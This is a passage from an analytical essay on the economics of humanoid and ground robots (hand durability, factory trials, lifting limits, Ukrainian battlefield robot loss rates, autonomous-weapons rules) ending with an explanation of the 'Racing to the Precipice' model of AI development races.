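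Better software can partly make up for a fragile body, because a more productive robot doesn't have to last as long to pay for itself. At the American wage, doubling the robot's output from 40% to 80% of a worker's cuts the break-even life by more than half. But better software has limits. In ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a roboticist says that solving the general robot brain tomorrow would be only about 20% of the way to any real impact.

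### Hands, gears and wires

A robot's maintenance cost per hour is the sum of each part's replacement cost divided by that part's lifetime in hours. One fragile, expensive part, often the hand on a humanoid, can therefore make a robot uneconomical even if its frame would last for decades.

Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. A supply-chain source told the Chinese outlet LatePost that Optimus hands cost more than $6,000 each and lasted about six weeks when the robots practised sorting parcels, according to Particle News. These figures are second-hand and come from an early version of the robot, but they illustrate how much hands could matter. If a pair costs $12,000 and works day and night for six weeks, the hands alone cost about $12 an hour. If the robot works 40 hours a week, they cost $50 an hour. A robot that does 40% of the work of someone paid $20 an hour saves only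 $8 an hour, so with hands like these it would lose money however long the rest of it lasted.

More recent evidence suggests that Tesla hasn't solved the problem. On its third-quarter earnings call in October 2026, chief executive Elon Musk estimated that Optimus would reach outside customers around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk first wanted better AI, a better electromechanical design, and a robot reliable enough to survive more than a month of work. An Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said its custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant wear, because they can't heal as human skin does.

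Musk has said that Optimus will cost $20,000 to $30,000 at full commercial scale, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. If a robot at that price lasted only a month of continuous running, or about 720 hours, it would cost $28 to $42 an hour before any repairs, which gives Tesla a reason to delay.

Tesla's output of Optimus robots rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Most of these robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection, and the commercial version still has to pass stricter durability tests. Tesla's shareholder letter calls the latest units its "first production-quality bots", according to Teslarati's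 *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. That phrase describes how well Tesla can make the robots, which could still wear out quickly.

Touch sensors are another weak point. Musk complained in October that it is hard to make sensors that deform elastically and don't break "after a few thousand cycles", according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder*. A robot that picks up one part every 50 seconds completes 3,000 cycles in about 42 hours, roughly one working week.

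Wires can also break after enough bending. Reflex, a robot company in Brooklyn, wants its wires to withstand at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. At one bend every three seconds, that would take almost 17,000 hours, close to the 18,000 in the optimistic case above. So at least one developer is aiming for a working life long enough to make a robot-hour very cheap.

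### What the factory trials measured

The most detailed public record of a humanoid robot at work comes from the American company Figure, which put its Figure 02 robots in a BMW car plant in South Carolina for 11 months. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The forearm failed more than any other hardware because it packs motors, electronics and cables into a small, hot space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model and removed the moving cables.

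Figure describes the hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. The hours also don't amount to a long working life. Holm (2026), in *2 Robots, 30,000 Cars, $8.67 Each*, reports that BMW used two robots. If they shared the 1,250 hours equally, each ran for about 625. Even if each ran for the full 1,250, neither reached the 1,700 hours that the cheapest case in the table requires.

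Holm also estimates that each robot-hour cost $104, about double the cost of a human worker. This estimate is shaky, because the article also gives a figure of $8.67 per car, which comes to $260,000 over 30,000 cars, or $208 an hour if the robots worked 1,250 hours in total. At either rate, the trial cost more than the labour it replaced. That isn't surprising, since BMW presumably ran it to learn something. But Centrum.cz notes that nobody has yet publicly documented a humanoid paying for itself on a production line.

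Robot makers publish success rates more readily than how long their robots last. In March 2026, humanoids from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi succeeded slightly more than 90% of the time at fitting self-tapping nuts in a car factory. They have since come within one percentage point of the 99% standard for a person at that station, according to Леви in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод*. Xiaomi has not disclosed how long the robots run between failures. Леви also reports that Figure's robots achieved over 99% accuracy with no human interventions per shift, but Figure's own page lists these as targets, and Assembly Magazine notes that the company shared no data on whether the robots met them.

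A robot's success rate is separate from its durability, since it can succeed at 99% of its attempts and still break down within a month. But the success rate affects running cost in a similar way, because somebody has to fix each mistake. The Figure robots loaded about 72 parts an hour. At that pace, a 90% success rate means about seven failures an hour, and 99% means fewer than one. If a worker paid $20 an hour takes five minutes to fix each failure, the failures cost $12 an hour at a 90% success rate and $1.20 at 99%.

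At a robotics conference in Boston in May, Aaron Parness of Amazon Robotics said that a 90% success rate was meaningless to anyone who wanted to deploy hundreds of robots, who would need more than 99%. Alberto Rodriguez, who leads development of Atlas at Boston Dynamics, warned that a company that builds hundreds of thousands of robots before they are reliable enough will have trouble with every one of them. Both remarks come from 머니투데이's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다…현장서 본 패러다임 대전환* (2026).

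### How much durability is enough?

Each extra hour of working life is worth less than the one before. For a robot at the H2's price, extending working life from 500 to 1,000 hours saves $30 per hour of work, while extending it from 9,000 to 18,000 hours saves $1.66. A buyer should still accept a somewhat higher price for the second improvement, but that saving would no longer determine whether to use a robot at all.

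A robot can also become obsolete before it wears out. Figure retired its Figure 02 fleet once Figure 03 was out. A robot working 10 hours a day, five days a week, takes almost seven years to reach 18,000 hours. A buyer who expects a much better model in two years has little reason to pay for the other five. Industrial arms often work for a decade or more, but they do jobs like welding, which change so little that a ten-year-old machine is still good enough. Humanoids may stay in use that long once their designs stop changing so fast.

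Cutting a robot's price lowers its capital cost per hour, just as extending its life does. The average cost of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times, and a robot would have to last about 3.6 times as long for the same saving per hour. A maker that finds it easier to cut the price than to extend the life will sell cheaper robots. But a breakdown costs the buyer more than the price of a replacement, because the production line may stop while somebody unpacks and calibrates the new robot.

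So far buyers have mostly chosen cheap robots. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, says Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability and limited use beyond entertainment and research, but estimates that the company makes a 67% gross margin on its flagship G1. A dance company that uses a robot for two hours a week needs it for only about 100 hours a year, so it would gain almost nothing from a machine that lasts 18,000 hours.

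Makers also have a more direct incentive to build robots that last if they lease them instead of selling them. A company that leases out a robot pays for all its breakdowns, including those a buyer would have to pay for after the warranty ended. Tesla plans to lease the first Optimus robots to selected warehouse customers so that it can take them back for mechanical improvements, according to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026).

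None of this requires superhuman durability. A person who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years puts in 72,000 hours, four times the optimistic figure for the robot, and heals from minor damage. The robot is better at working nights and weekends, which helps a firm get its money back sooner. A robot that outlasts a human career would mainly be worth buying for places where repairs are very expensive, such as the seabed or the inside of a damaged reactor.

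### Paying for strength

A robot that can lift *s* kilograms can do tasks worth *V*(*s*) a year and costs *C*(*s*) a year, including the costs of its weight, energy use, guarding and liability. An extra kilogram of lifting capacity is worth buying only if it raises *V* by more than it raises *C*.

The drawbacks of extra strength compound. Stronger motors are heavier, and the legs have to carry them. A larger battery can supply the extra energy, but its own weight drains it faster, according to Hindustan Times. A machine strong enough for arduous labour is also probably dangerous to people near it, according to the same article. The buyer may then need sensors that slow the robot when somebody approaches, or fences, which take up floor space and keep the robot away from the people it was supposed to help.

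On the value side, much depends on what there is to lift. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes an equation for how much a worker should lift with both hands:

recommended limit = 23 kg × *HM* × *VM* × *DM* × *AM* × *FM* × *CM*

The 23 kilograms is the limit under ideal conditions. NIOSH chose it so that at least three quarters of women, and almost all men, would find the lift acceptable. Each of the other terms is a multiplier of at most 1 that lowers the limit for one difficulty: holding the load away from the body, starting too high or too low, moving it far up or down, twisting, lifting often, or having a poor grip. For example, a worker might lift a box from the floor to a table 75 centimetres high, starting with the box's centre 50 centimetres in front of their ankles. The first three terms are then 0.5, 0.775 and 0.88, so even with good handles,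 no twisting and only an occasional lift, the limit is about 8 kilograms.

The limit is a recommendation, and plenty of people lift more. But employers who follow it, or similar rules elsewhere, buy parts in smaller boxes and install hoists for the heavy ones. In those workplaces, the value of extra strength rises quickly up to about 20 kilograms and then levels off. Current humanoids often still lift less than that. Heymanoid's *H2* has a rated payload of about 7 kilograms per arm, so a somewhat stronger H2 could do a lot more warehouse work. Atlas can already lift 50 kilograms, more than most loads one person is supposed to lift alone.

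Suppose a warehouse has 20 robots that can each lift 20 kilograms, and 30 parcels a day are too heavy for them. Two people move each heavy parcel in two minutes, which takes two hours of labour a day and costs about $10,000 a year at $20 an hour and 250 working days. If a robot that can lift 60 kilograms costs $5,000 a year more than an ordinary one, the warehouse should buy one. It should not buy a second, because the first already moves all the heavy parcels. A firm can therefore have a use for a strong robot and still want 19 out of 20 to be no stronger than a person.

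The main reason to buy a humanoid is that it can work in a building designed for people, and this makes the cap tighter. Most car plants are designed around human height, reach and grip, and Centrum.cz reports that rebuilding one for conventional automation often costs more than the machines. The loads in these plants also suit people, so a buyer who wants to avoid rebuilding has little use for a robot that can lift 200 kilograms.

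This cap could loosen over time. British builders' merchants switched from 50-kilogram bags of cement to 25-kilogram ones to spare people's backs. If robots did most of the carrying, suppliers might go back to heavier bags, which need less packaging and fewer trips. Forklifts similarly made it sensible to ship goods on pallets that weigh a tonne. The change would probably be slow, though, because a supplier can't switch while some of its customers still lift by hand.

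Mining, construction and heavy assembly differ because many of their loads can't be split into smaller pieces. A tyre for a large mining truck weighs around five tonnes, and a steel beam or glass panel for an office block may weigh several hundred kilograms. *V*(*s*) therefore has a second steep part, which a buyer who applies the rule one kilogram at a time would miss by stopping too early. Going from 30 to 60 kilograms might gain a building site very little, while going from 30 to 500 could replace a crew and a crane hire. Neo1's makers hope to reach this market. But cranes are already available, so general-purpose strength is worth only what it adds to a crane and a skilled operator, perhaps in awkward spaces where the load needs careful fitting as well as lifting.

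Some factories are already buying heavier machines. In January 2026, Galbot introduced the S1, a two-armed robot on wheels for heavy loads in industry and logistics. By March it had completed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. A wheeled base carries heavy loads more easily than legs do, and factory floors are flat enough for wheels.

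Many buyers need control more than force. Driving a small self-tapping screw into wood, for example, takes precision and force at the same time, and a stronger arm wouldn't help if it stripped the screw. Musk, who gives this example, says no one has yet demonstrated the task with a robot.

Extra strength can also make a robot more durable. Under the standard formula for ball bearings, a bearing's life is proportional to the cube of the ratio between its rated load and the load it carries. On the same job, a bearing rated for 25% more load lasts about twice as long, and one rated for double the load lasts eight times as long. A developer who wants joints to last for years may therefore make them much stronger than the work requires, then limit their force in software. So customers who asked only for a durable robot could get one that is stronger than they need.

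### Forecasts and deployments

In 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley forecast that more than a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050, in a market worth about $5 trillion a year. Ngo (2026) reports in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* that RBC Capital Markets, another investment bank, projects a market of $9 trillion by 2050. Banks like these earn fees when companies issue shares and when investors trade them, so they benefit from excitement about a new industry. Nobody will hold their analysts to a forecast for 2050, though the analysts may believe what they wrote.

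Forecasts for nearer years are much smaller. Morgan Stanley itself expected sales of around 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). IDC (2026), a market research company, forecasts world shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. Research companies also have an interest in these forecasts, because they sell reports to the industry they measure, but the 2030 forecast can be checked fairly soon.

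Researchers disagree on how many humanoids makers shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The counts may differ partly because people disagree about what a humanoid is. Unitree objects to counting robots on wheels, which its rival Agibot sells, according to Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado*.

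The counts also seem to conflict on how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research puts more than 60% of shipments in entertainment, data collection and research. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's finding that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Both could be right if "commercial" includes paid performances. In Counterpoint's breakdown, which Xataka gives in full, entertainment (33.6%), guiding visitors (19%), manufacturing (12.8%) and logistics (4.9%) add up to about 70%.

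Manufacturing and logistics make up 17.7% of Counterpoint's total, or about 3,900 robots in six months. Buyers in these industries have the most reason to care about durability, and some may also care about strength. Many of their projects are still small. Renault, which runs 11,000 conventional industrial robots, plans to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, according to Centrum.cz. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's third-quarter results gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

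Still, Counterpoint's total was up nearly 300% on a year earlier, and Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to approach 60,000 for all of 2026, with revenue of about $1.6 billion. Reaching 100 million robots a year by 2050 from there would take growth of about 36% a year, which is high for such a long period but far below the current rate.

How long the robots last determines whether building 100 million a year would be enough. To keep a billion in use, makers would have to replace 100 million a year if each lasted ten years, and 333 million if each lasted three. Carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If humanoids wore out after a month, the industry would need to build 12 billion a year, so Morgan Stanley's forecast depends partly on someone making the hands more durable.

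## What do states and armed forces gain from such machines?

Armed forces can use robots for jobs in which soldiers might die. Commanders have to weigh those lives as well as the cost, so they can justify a machine that would never pay for itself by replacing paid workers in a warehouse. But keeping soldiers out of danger does not always require a robot that is strong, durable or intelligent.

### What each job requires

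The main military reason for using robots is to spare soldiers, and remote control is enough for that. Near the front in Ukraine, both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front line. In UNIAN's *Не новые дроны, а сервис*, Ukrainian platoon commander Andriy Kushnirov says a person on a supply run through the worst areas is certain to die. A tracked robot can make the same trip while its operator sits in a basement far away.

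Robots that work in radiation, poisonous chemicals or fire need particular kinds of durability. At Chernobyl in 1986, remote-controlled machines failed on the roof beside the wrecked reactor, and soldiers cleared the radioactive debris with shovels, a minute or two at a time. Better shielding for the electronics would have helped more than stronger arms. Robots that handle chemicals need sealed joints and washable surfaces. Neither kind of work requires superhuman reasoning, but thick concrete can block radio signals, so a robot needs a cable or enough autonomy to find its own way.

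Wheels and tracks are a cheap way to give a machine the strength to carry heavier loads. Ukraine's ground robots carry 200 to 700 kilograms (Indyukhova, 2026, *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*). That is many times what a soldier can carry, but ordinary for a small vehicle.

Robots also don't sleep, and their operators can work in shifts. They need some durability for this, though less than one might expect. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025, but needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes a unit that drove one Termit robot for 88.5 hours in a month, over 18 sorties. A factory robot working two eight-hour shifts a day would run that long in less than six days.

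Armed forces want better reasoning mainly to make decisions faster. Some decisions need only quick reactions. For example, warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, because a crew might have only seconds to respond. Software that inferred an opponent's plan from thousands of reports and proposed a response within minutes would be far more useful, and it could run in a data centre.

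As a machine gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Sankaet Pathak runs Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup that makes humanoids for industry and war. He expects his robots to need fully autonomous decisions in some urgent situations, according to the Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*. Jamming is another reason for autonomy, since a remote-controlled robot may be useless once it loses its signal.

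### In service: wheels and tracks

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) reports that the government contracted 25,000 robots in the first half of the year, twice as many as in all of 2025, and wants makers to produce 50,000 by the end of December.

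Most of this work is transport. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2% are combat, according to War on the Rocks' *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tonnes in January 2025 to 300 tonnes a year later.

The mission counts come from a system that rewards units for successful missions with points they can spend on equipment. It doesn't count failed missions, so the totals don't include a loss rate. Units' experience with the robots also varies widely. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations, while UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* puts their share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%.

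People still drive most of these robots remotely. In the November mission that UA.News describes, a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without an operator, but soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. Driving without an operator helps when the enemy jams the signal, but the robot is still much less able than a human driver to handle an unfamiliar road.

Robots have also fought, though the results are harder to establish. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* reports a claim by Ukraine's Khartiia Corps that an operation in Kupiansk in February killed ten Russians without sending soldiers onto the battlefield. In July an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, which Ukrainian commandos had raided in person two years earlier. Russian sources say their drones defeated an attack by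 28 robots near Lyman in late October. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* notes that Ukraine's command had not confirmed it as of 6 November.

Russia uses ground robots too, but claims about its losses conflict. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). Unless the two counts cover different things, at least one must be wrong.

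Wheels and tracks limit what these machines can take over. RAND notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade through places that stop a ground robot, and Kirichenko says soldiers are still needed to clear and hold ground in towns.

### On trial: humanoids

In towns, a human shape could help a military robot get through stairwells, ladders, basements and narrow corridors, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told CNBC. Foundation's co-founder Mike LeBlanc wants a robot that can use any weapon a person can, so that an army wouldn't have to buy new weapons for it, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*.

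China's armed forces are seriously studying humanoid robots. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents for an investigation that The Indian Express carries as *From dance floor to war*. In 2025 the People's Liberation Army sought to buy a humanoid, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data for such robots. A study from its National University of Defense Technology modelled six combat robots working with troops to clear a building, using equipment the researchers expected within five to ten years. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, has presented Fuxi, a humanoid that a person can control remotely, for sentry duty and reconnaissance.

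Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit. The US Army's humanoid competition is also at an early stage. Up to ten finalists were due to test their machines in 2026, with at most $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. That is a small sum for an army of this size, which suggests it is interested in humanoids but not yet strongly committed to them.

Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February for trials in logistics and reconnaissance. The MK-1 lifts only 20 kilograms, and it lacked waterproofing and sufficient battery life. According to InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026), the trials showed that a field robot has to be able to get up after a fall and needs stronger joints and a longer running time. The company then presented the MK2, which it says carries 91 kilograms and withstands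 rain and dust.

In this case, a military trial pushed a developer towards a stronger and tougher body. Pathak had promised "superhuman abilities" for the new model, but a fit soldier can carry a wounded comrade of about 91 kilograms for a short distance. The robot would have to carry that load much farther, or over ground that people can't cross, to be superhuman.

Foundation has $24 million in research contracts with the American armed forces and plans early production of the MK2 for 2027. InternetUA reports that the company fell behind on wages in October. It is unclear whether the research contracts will lead to large orders. Foundation's reported plan to build up to 50,000 humanoids by the end of 2027 therefore looks very optimistic.

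### Many cheap robots or one tough one?

Ukraine's experience gives commanders a strong reason not to want durable robots. If the enemy will probably destroy a robot within a week, an army gains nothing from joints that last ten years. A machine cheap enough to lose on purpose can spare soldiers just as well.

Suppose a robot costs *P* and has a chance *q* of being lost on each mission. If it completes every mission it survives, it completes (1 − *q*)/*q* missions on average before it is lost. Ignoring running costs,

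cost per completed mission = *P* × *q* / (1 − *q*).

A robot-unit commander says ground robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near Kupiansk (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). If a robot typically completes three missions and is lost on the fourth, the chance of losing it on any one mission, *q*, is 25%. Around Pokrovsk in late 2025, only about one robot in three reached the city (BBC, *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops*), so *q* was about 67% even without counting losses on the journey back.

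Prices vary even more than loss rates. 24 Kanal's *Украинский разработчик поразил, сколько НРК может производить ежегодно* gives prices of $7,000 to $12,000 for disposable robots and up to $20,000 for a fully equipped one from the Ukrainian maker RoverTech, which wants its machines to survive many missions. In Novyny.LIVE's *$10K Ukrainian combat robots outperform $400K Western systems*, a Ukrainian company commander says that $10,000 local robots outperform $400,000 Western ones, but he offers no measurements.

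The table shows how rarely the enemy would have to destroy a more expensive robot for it to match a $10,000 one.

| Chance of losing the $10,000 robot on each mission | Its cost per completed mission | Break-even chance of loss for a $20,000 robot | Break-even chance of loss for a $400,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (Pokrovsk, 2025) | $20,000 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 25% (Kupiansk, 2026) | $3,333 | 14% | 0.8% |
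| 7% (Kupiansk, earlier) | $769 | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Armour and a better radio might plausibly cut the chance of loss from 25% to 14%, so the $20,000 robot could be a good purchase. The $400,000 robot would have to survive more than 99% of its missions near Kupiansk. That would be hard because a basic FPV drone costs about $600, so the enemy could use more than 600 drones to destroy the robot and still spend less than the robot cost.

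RoverTech is aiming for about 200 missions per robot, at a cost of only $100 per mission. To average that many under fire, a robot would need a chance of loss of about 0.5% per mission. If the chance stayed at 25%, the robot would complete only three missions on average, even if its gearbox could last 200. An army under heavy attack therefore has much more reason to pay for robots that resist damage than for robots that wear out slowly.

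If the robot is carrying something worth *K* that would be lost with it, the cost per mission rises to (*P* + *K*) × *q* / (1 − *q*). Suppose armour doubles the robot's price from $10,000 to $20,000 but cuts the chance of loss only from 25% to 20%. With worthless cargo, the unarmoured robot costs less, at $3,333 per mission against $5,000. With a $100,000 radar on board, the armoured one costs less, at $30,000 against about $36,700. The case for armour is stronger still if the robot is carrying a wounded soldier.

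Even in rescues, sending more robots can sometimes make up for their lack of durability. War on the Rocks describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. His side lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive. At $10,000 each, the six lost robots would have cost $60,000. But this worked only because he could survive the wait, and a soldier who was bleeding heavily probably couldn't have.

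Durable machines are also the better choice where replacements are hard to get, as on a ship or a distant expedition that has to bring its own spares. Durability matters on quiet duties too, because a robot guarding a base far from the front may face so little danger that it wears out before an enemy destroys it.

Durability is worthless in a machine that blows itself up. UA.News' *A Ukrainian company has unveiled the ultra-lightweight ground robot "Krit"* describes a 4.6-kilogram tracked robot that carries explosives and costs 25,000 hryvnias, or about $600. VietNamNet's *Biến Ukraine thành 'thao trường' tỷ USD* puts Foundation's estimated lease for a Phantom MK-1 at $100,000 a year, which would buy about 170 Krits or ten ordinary $10,000 robots. At Kupiansk's loss rate, the ten robots would complete about 30 missions in total and deliver six tonnes, at 200 kilograms per mission. An MK-1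 carrying 20 kilograms would need 300 trips to deliver the same weight.

That comparison understates the value of a humanoid for jobs a tracked robot can't do, such as searching an upper floor. But a commander would probably want humanoids only for those jobs and keep buying cheap vehicles for the rest. Durable robots also become outdated quickly in this war. One Ukrainian developer told 24 Kanal that its robots get a major overhaul about every six months.

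Ukraine's spending fits this preference. News Anyway reports that the country's defence ministry spent roughly $330 million on more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare systems through a digital marketplace between January and the summer of 2026. That averages about $1,800 each.

Armies also have a reason to keep expensive reasoning out of robots they expect to lose. RAND points out that the onboard computing power needed to handle a battlefield makes each loss more costly, but computing elsewhere depends on a link the enemy can jam. An army may well want superhuman software for its headquarters and only modest software for these robots.

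### Humanoids as a strategic industry

A government can want a humanoid industry before its army has much use for humanoids. China promotes them as a strategic emerging industry and hopes to see them in manufacturing, logistics and consumer products. Investors have responded eagerly. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai in August, valuing the company at about $50 billion, according to Khaleej Times. That valuation is about 30 times the revenue Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid makers worldwide to earn in 2026, although Unitree also sells robot dogs.

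States gain partly from the supply chain behind these machines. In *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, the roboticist Walia (2026) argues that China's sprinting robots matter because they show it can combine motors, gears, sensors, software and factories in one industrial system. Those parts and skills can go into other machines, including weapons. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate that Chinese makers shipped about 95% of the world's humanoids in 2025. China's army could therefore draw on a large civilian industry without paying for all of its development.

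Walia also thinks the mechanical problems of humanoids are largely solved. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's trouble making hands that last or the faults Foundation found in Ukraine.

State support can keep developers working on humanoids while private demand is weak. It doesn't necessarily make the machines more durable, because a government that wants a large industry may be satisfied if cheap robots sell well. Rivalry with other states strengthens a government's desire for a large industry, and may lead it to build machines it would not otherwise have wanted.

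### What a rule on autonomous weapons would restrict

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

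About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN convention under which they met has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection can block a new rule. Meanwhile, national policies allow some autonomy. The United States requires legal review, realistic testing and "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, while China's defence ministry says AI weapons should remain under human control.

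The proposed rules would restrict autonomy in attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that such weapons do not have to use AI.

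These definitions depend on whether people choose the targets and order the attacks, not on how strong or durable the machine is. They would exclude a four-metre armoured humanoid if a soldier chose each target and fired by remote control, but include a robot the size of a Krit that chose its own targets. They would also exclude software with superhuman skill at planning a campaign, provided that people still selected the targets and ordered the attacks. A binding rule could therefore reduce the military gain from letting machines fire on their own, but armies could still make them stronger, tougher and better at other tasks.

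## Does competition push developers further than they would go alone?

Companies, like states, can fear that a rival will develop a technology first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic, which he runs, builds a technology he considers dangerous. If it didn't, he writes, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would have AI to themselves. Researchers call this pressure "race dynamics", in which rivals give up caution for speed because each fears that another will get there first.

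Competition could lead developers to take less care, work faster, or build something they would rather nobody built. The best-known formal model is about how much care developers take.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

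A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1, because it gains nothing by hurrying.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the rival, because that is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the rival has no reason to overtake as long as

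*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

With *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose *s* = 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.3. At *s* = 0.4, the rival gets about 0.2 whether it wins or lets the leader win, so it stays behind. With *e* = 1, the leader has to lower *s* to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

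The leader wins in both cases, so the rival does harm just by being close behind. When *e* = 0.5, both teams would be better off if the leader took full precautions. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the rival would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the rival could then win at a safety level just under 0.8, so the teams need an agreement that the rival can't profit from breaking. When *e* = 1, the rival wouldn't want an agreement, because it gets nothing from the leader's success.

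The paper also covers cases with more teams and cases where teams have less information. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so a large *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
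|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams increases the danger throughout the table, except at high values of *μ* when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Having no information about capabilities is always at least as safe as having some. But the paper's abstract is too strong in claiming that danger rises the more teams know, because at *e* = 0.5 it is safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

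### What the race model assumes

Most of the danger in the model comes from how much winning is worth. If the company in second place can still sell its product, it loses little when a rival wins, so *e* is small and the leader can take full safety precautions with only a modest lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to include a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profit, which would make winning less valuable to them.

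The model also assumes that cutting safety always speeds up development, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that every team judges the danger correctly. Teams that overestimate their own safety would take larger risks even with no enmity between them.

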